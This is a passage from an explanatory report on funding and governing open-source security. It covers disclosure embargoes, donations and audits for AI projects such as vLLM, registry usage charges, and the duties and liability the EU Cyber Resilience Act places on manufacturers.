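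- It is clear who may use the resource.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people contribute roughly in line with what they get.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help change them.
- Someone accountable to the users monitors the resource and their behavior.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offenses.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to organize themselves.
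- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own responsibilities.

The distros list does well on membership and contributions because its members are distributors who need early access for their work and share the chores. Akrites also has clear members, and its fee tiers tie payment to benefits. Gold Eagle does worse on contributions because American taxpayers fund fixes that everyone can use, but it has the government's approval by definition. The 2015 information-sharing law gives private schemes some of that approval. Eclipse's federation would fit the last condition best.

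Maintainers have the most to lose from bad rules, and Akrites promises to work on their terms, but its launch announcement doesn't include a vote for them. A seat for maintainers who don't work for member companies would be easy to add and would help ease fears of takeovers.

Any embargo is difficult to monitor. Chainguard published its software openly, so everyone could see what it did and when, but the person behind the anonymous post was much harder to identify. If 100 organizations have the same information, any of them could have leaked it. Giving each one slightly different documents might help trace a leaked file, but it wouldn't catch someone who passes on a hint in conversation.

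In its advance notice, quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), the PHP team reserved the right to end the embargo early if details became public or there was evidence of attacks. Lorenc relied on nearly the same exception, but disagreed with the PHP team about what counts as evidence and who decides, and there was no quick way to settle it. Akrites could name a person to make that decision at any hour, and define in advance whether probing is enough to end an embargo.

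A pooled team would also need penalties. Lorenc apologized for the stress he had caused but stood by his decision. If a member broke an embargo, the team could tell it about the next flaw a day later than the others, and expel it only if it broke another. Even the delay could be awkward to impose, because Chainguard is a founding member of Akrites and supplies some of its engineers.

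## Funding and legal duties: who is made to pay

Akrites can discipline its members, but it has no power over the many companies that use open-source software and have joined nothing. There are five main ways to shift the cost of security from maintainers to the people who benefit:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Companies that choose to give | Projects get audits and tools, but other companies can carry on as before |
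| Paid maintainers | An employer or a grant-giver | Someone has working hours for reviews and fixes |
| Usage charges | Heavy users of a registry | They have a reason to stop wasteful downloads |
| Public money | Taxpayers | Projects get work that no company would buy alone |
| Legal duty | Companies that sell software, and their customers through prices | Sellers have to check and patch what they sell |

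### Donations from technology companies

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven donors represent five companies, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS said it was giving $2.5 million. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money.

In a group of five companies, the others can notice if one doesn't contribute, so this looks like one of Olson's intermediate groups. Several of the five also make the AI models behind so many reports to maintainers. AWS explained its gift by saying that such models were beginning to outpace security researchers at finding bugs in critical code. Companies that sell these models have a private reason to donate, because they have reputations to protect.

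The $12.5 million is more than twice what Alpha-Omega invested in 14 projects in 2025 ($5.8 million), but a small fraction of the $5 billion behind Lightwell. At $250,000 a year each, it would pay 50 security engineers for one year, after which they would need new donors. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, warned in the funding announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools are causing, though he thought OpenSSF could help maintainers with triage.

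Evidence about results is weaker than evidence about spending. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 60 audits and other engagements, and 52 fixed vulnerabilities. Dividing $5.8 million by 52 gives about $110,000 per fix, but this overstates the cost because the money also paid for staff and tools, and the two figures may not cover the same work. The report also can't show how many of the vulnerabilities would have been fixed without the funding.

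GitHub added $5.5 million to its Secure Open Source Fund, partly in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Particle.news' *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort*. Maintainers can use the credits to run scanners but not to cover their living expenses. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. That saves the projects a great deal of sorting, although the reported problems still need to be fixed.

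### What AI projects have received

vLLM got the kind of audit that the thousand firms in the earlier example would not buy. The founder of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organizes audits, offered the project a free security review. Alpha-Omega paid for an audit, and the security company X41 D-Sec carried it out. Alpha-Omega announced the results in October 2026.

An X41 audit, probably the same one, had already uncovered a critical flaw that became public in June. According to CERT.UG's notice on CVE-2026-48746, an attacker could forge the Host header and use the model without a key. The same method worked against LiteLLM. The flaw had been in vLLM since version 0.3.0, and more than 2,000 contributors and a large number of users had not got it fixed before the audit.

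Other AI projects have had similar help:

- **PyTorch and LangChain.** Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) announced audits of both. Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch, the part of PyTorch that runs models on phones and other devices, in early 2026.
- **25 AI projects.** In late 2024, Alpha-Omega and OSTIF began a security check of popular AI projects with the company Ada Logics, as Korczynski and Korczynski describe.
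- **OpenClaw.** An audit under OpenAI's Patch the Planet confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) says the project has repaired everything it could act on.
- **Apache's AI-related projects.** The Apache Software Foundation launched a $10 million initiative in April 2026, starting with a donation of $1.75 million.

Most of this money buys one-off audits, which go out of date. At its June rate of 64 changes a day, vLLM would have merged about 8,500 changes between the disclosure of the Host header flaw and the announcement of the audit's results. Audits also tend to go to projects that are already famous. Alpha-Omega's "rapid security reviews" are a cheaper option for packages that much AI code depends on, such as NumPy and Pandas. The reviewer and the project each aim to spend less than a couple of hours, so a review can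 suggest obvious improvements but will rarely find a subtle flaw.

### Somebody has to fix what an audit finds

The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that supports open-source software, paid for audits of both PyPI and PHP. At PyPI, Alpha-Omega was already paying an employee's salary, which let him concentrate on fixing the audit's findings quickly, according to PyPI (2026).

PHP's 2024 security audit took two months. According to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), a limited budget restricted it to the most critical parts of the code. Follow-up work found early signs of one of the two critical flaws that PHP fixed in October 2026. The audit was therefore useful, but users waited about two years for the fix.

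The comparison is slightly unfair to PHP, because PyPI can change its own website without breaking other people's programs. Money was also only part of PHP's trouble, since funding couldn't settle the security team's disagreement over the fix. The team includes volunteers and developers paid by the PHP Foundation. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, notes that it runs separately from the foundation, so the foundation presumably couldn't order a solution. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the foundation now wants companies that run on PHP to fund its security.

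Paying people to work alongside maintainers seems to produce results faster. In May 2026, the PHP Foundation announced an Alpha-Omega grant for a team to help projects written in PHP. The foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that the team talked to 35 maintainers and shared hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, which led to nearly a hundred public fixes. Some of those fixes may have been easy, and one month is a short trial. Still, the report counts fixes, which most funders don't do.

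### Charging heavy users

A registry's costs grow with every download, but its donations don't. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, complains that the organizations behind registries are "funded like charities". In September 2025, eight organizations, including those behind PyPI and the main registries for Java and Rust, signed OpenSSF's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), which argues that large commercial users should pay more of the cost.

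*Why Irresponsible Users Put Open Source Security on Shaky Ground* (Bradbury, 2025) reports that 1% of the internet addresses using Maven Central, the Java registry, accounted for 83% of its bandwidth. The average address in that group therefore used nearly 500 times as much as the average address outside it. Some of this use is reasonable, because one address can belong to a company with thousands of developers, but some comes from automated systems that needlessly download the same package again for every code change instead of keeping a copy.

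The signatories suggest three remedies:

- partnerships in which companies pay in proportion to their use, or in return for some strategic benefit
- faster or more reliable service for high-volume users who pay, with ordinary use still free
- paid extras, such as usage statistics

Unlike a donation, a charge lets a company lower its bill by cutting wasteful downloads. A registry can also enforce the charge by slowing down heavy users that don't pay, an option a project doesn't have with someone who already has its code. But the money would go to the registry first, and maintainers would benefit only if it freed up donations for them. Companies that respond by keeping their own copies of packages would also have to delete malicious ones themselves, because a PyPI quarantine doesn't remove packages from a company's private store.

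It isn't clear how much, if anything, heavy users have paid since the statement. Hugging Face, which distributes most model files, wasn't among the original signatories. A single company covers its costs and could decide to stop. Bradbury describes how Broadcom stopped updating most of Bitnami's free container images in 2025 and steered users toward paid versions.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on manufacturers, meaning companies that sell hardware or software in the EU under their own name. They pay for whatever those duties require, but the Act doesn't collect money from them. The duty to report attacks took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest follows on 11 December 2027.

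Red Hat's AI Inference Server is built on vLLM. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) lists some builds of the product as affected by a vLLM flaw and others as unaffected, so someone at Red Hat had to determine which builds the flaw affected.

Suppose a smaller company in Munich sells hospitals a chat assistant that runs vLLM on their own servers. At 9:00 on a Monday, a hospital sends it logs proving that someone has used the Host header flaw to get in. Under the rules that the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out, the company has to do the following:

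1. By 9:00 on Tuesday, it sends an early warning.
2. By 9:00 on Thursday, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report.

The reports go to Germany's national response team through a shared website, and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The German team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The company has to report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it, so a researcher telling the company about the flaw would not have been enough to trigger the duty.

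That limits the extra work but gives companies a reason not to look for attacks. The time limit for reporting starts when a company becomes aware of an attack, so a company that never checks its customers' logs has fewer reports to file.

The duties that begin in December 2027 should do more for vLLM itself. Article 13 of the act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including open-source ones. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, fix it in its own product, and share the code for any fix it has written. Today the Munich company can patch its own copy of vLLM and tell nobody. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. LiteLLM, for example, fixes only its last four release lines, so manufacturers that use it will have to upgrade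 their products regularly or pay someone to repair old versions.

A manufacturer that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act exempts open-source software that its makers don't supply as part of a commercial activity, and a volunteer who contributes a patch to vLLM doesn't become responsible for the Munich company's product. A foundation that provides lasting support for software meant for commercial use is an "open-source software steward". The PyTorch Foundation would probably count as one for vLLM. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with regulators, but they don't face fines. From December 2027, they must also report attacks, though ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) limits this duty to cases where they are involved in development.

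The act has a large gap for AI because it covers products, and many AI companies run models on their own servers and sell access only as an online service. A company that uses vLLM this way generally falls outside the act, although other EU rules may apply.

Early experience mostly concerns the reporting website and doesn't show whether the reports lead to faster fixes. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes a first version that is only in English and can't receive reports automatically from a company's own systems, so employees have to type each notification into a form. A company that picks the wrong country's response team may have to submit its report again.

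The reports could also leak. If a notification reached all 27 national teams and ENISA, and each had the 1% chance of a leak assumed earlier for an embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. Secrecy matters less here than it did for PHP, because at least one attacker already knows about an exploited flaw, but a leak could still bring in many more attackers. In December 2025, the Commission adopted more detailed rules on when a national team may delay passing on a notification.

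### The case for liability

Fines go to governments and don't compensate customers who have lost data. A separate EU directive on defective products lets individuals claim compensation from manufacturers for harm caused by defective software, including open-source parts that the manufacturer built in. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and businesses can't use it to recover their own losses.

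Sharma thinks sellers can prevent harm most cheaply, and compares software to cars, where the law can hold every company in the supply chain responsible for a defect it could have found and fixed. The best evidence for this view is that devices can remain vulnerable for years after maintainers release a fix. The developers of OpenSSL released a patch for Heartbleed, a serious flaw in its encryption code, on the day it became public in 2014. More than 41,000 devices were still vulnerable in July 2022, and grants to OpenSSL's developers could not have fixed them.

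One objection is that sellers will pass the work back to volunteers. Sharma reports that they already send maintainers "gargantuan questionnaires" about their security practices, and the registries say in their statement that the Cyber Resilience Act is adding to the demand for documents. If 500 sellers each sent vLLM a form that took an hour, answering them would take one person about three months of full-time work. Maintainers can refuse, publish one answer for everyone or charge for the service, but a volunteer may not feel able to ignore a large company. A law could help by stating that a seller can't meet its duty by sending a form.

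Companies seem unlikely to respond to liability by abandoning open source on a large scale. Bradbury cites a 2024 Harvard Business School study which found that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source disappeared. A seller would also be liable for code it wrote itself, so replacing vLLM wouldn't remove the risk. Dropping an obscure package is much easier, and may be the right decision if nobody maintains it.

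The objection about jurisdiction is harder to answer, because European rules don't bind a company that sells only in the United States or China. Sharma points out that the US requirement to give customers a list of a product's software components applied only to companies that sell to the federal government. Fixes that manufacturers send upstream because of European law will help users everywhere, so customers in Europe may pay for security that others get free. The EU would then be like the cloud provider that bought the audit. Everyone would still be better off than with no audit, provided the EU thinks its own benefit is worth the price.

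In a November 2026 article on the PHP flaws, OpenSSF argues that governments should both fund upstream work and make downstream companies take responsibility. It wants funders to pay for audits and for the expertise, testing and maintenance needed to resolve what the audits find. It also says sellers should make updates practical by default, because customers shouldn't need specialist knowledge to make up for weaknesses the seller could have avoided. OpenSSF had already made faster adoption of fixed components its first priority in its 2023 advice to the US government. Under these proposals, the hospitals in Munich would get a patched assistant from its seller without having to know that it contains vLLM.
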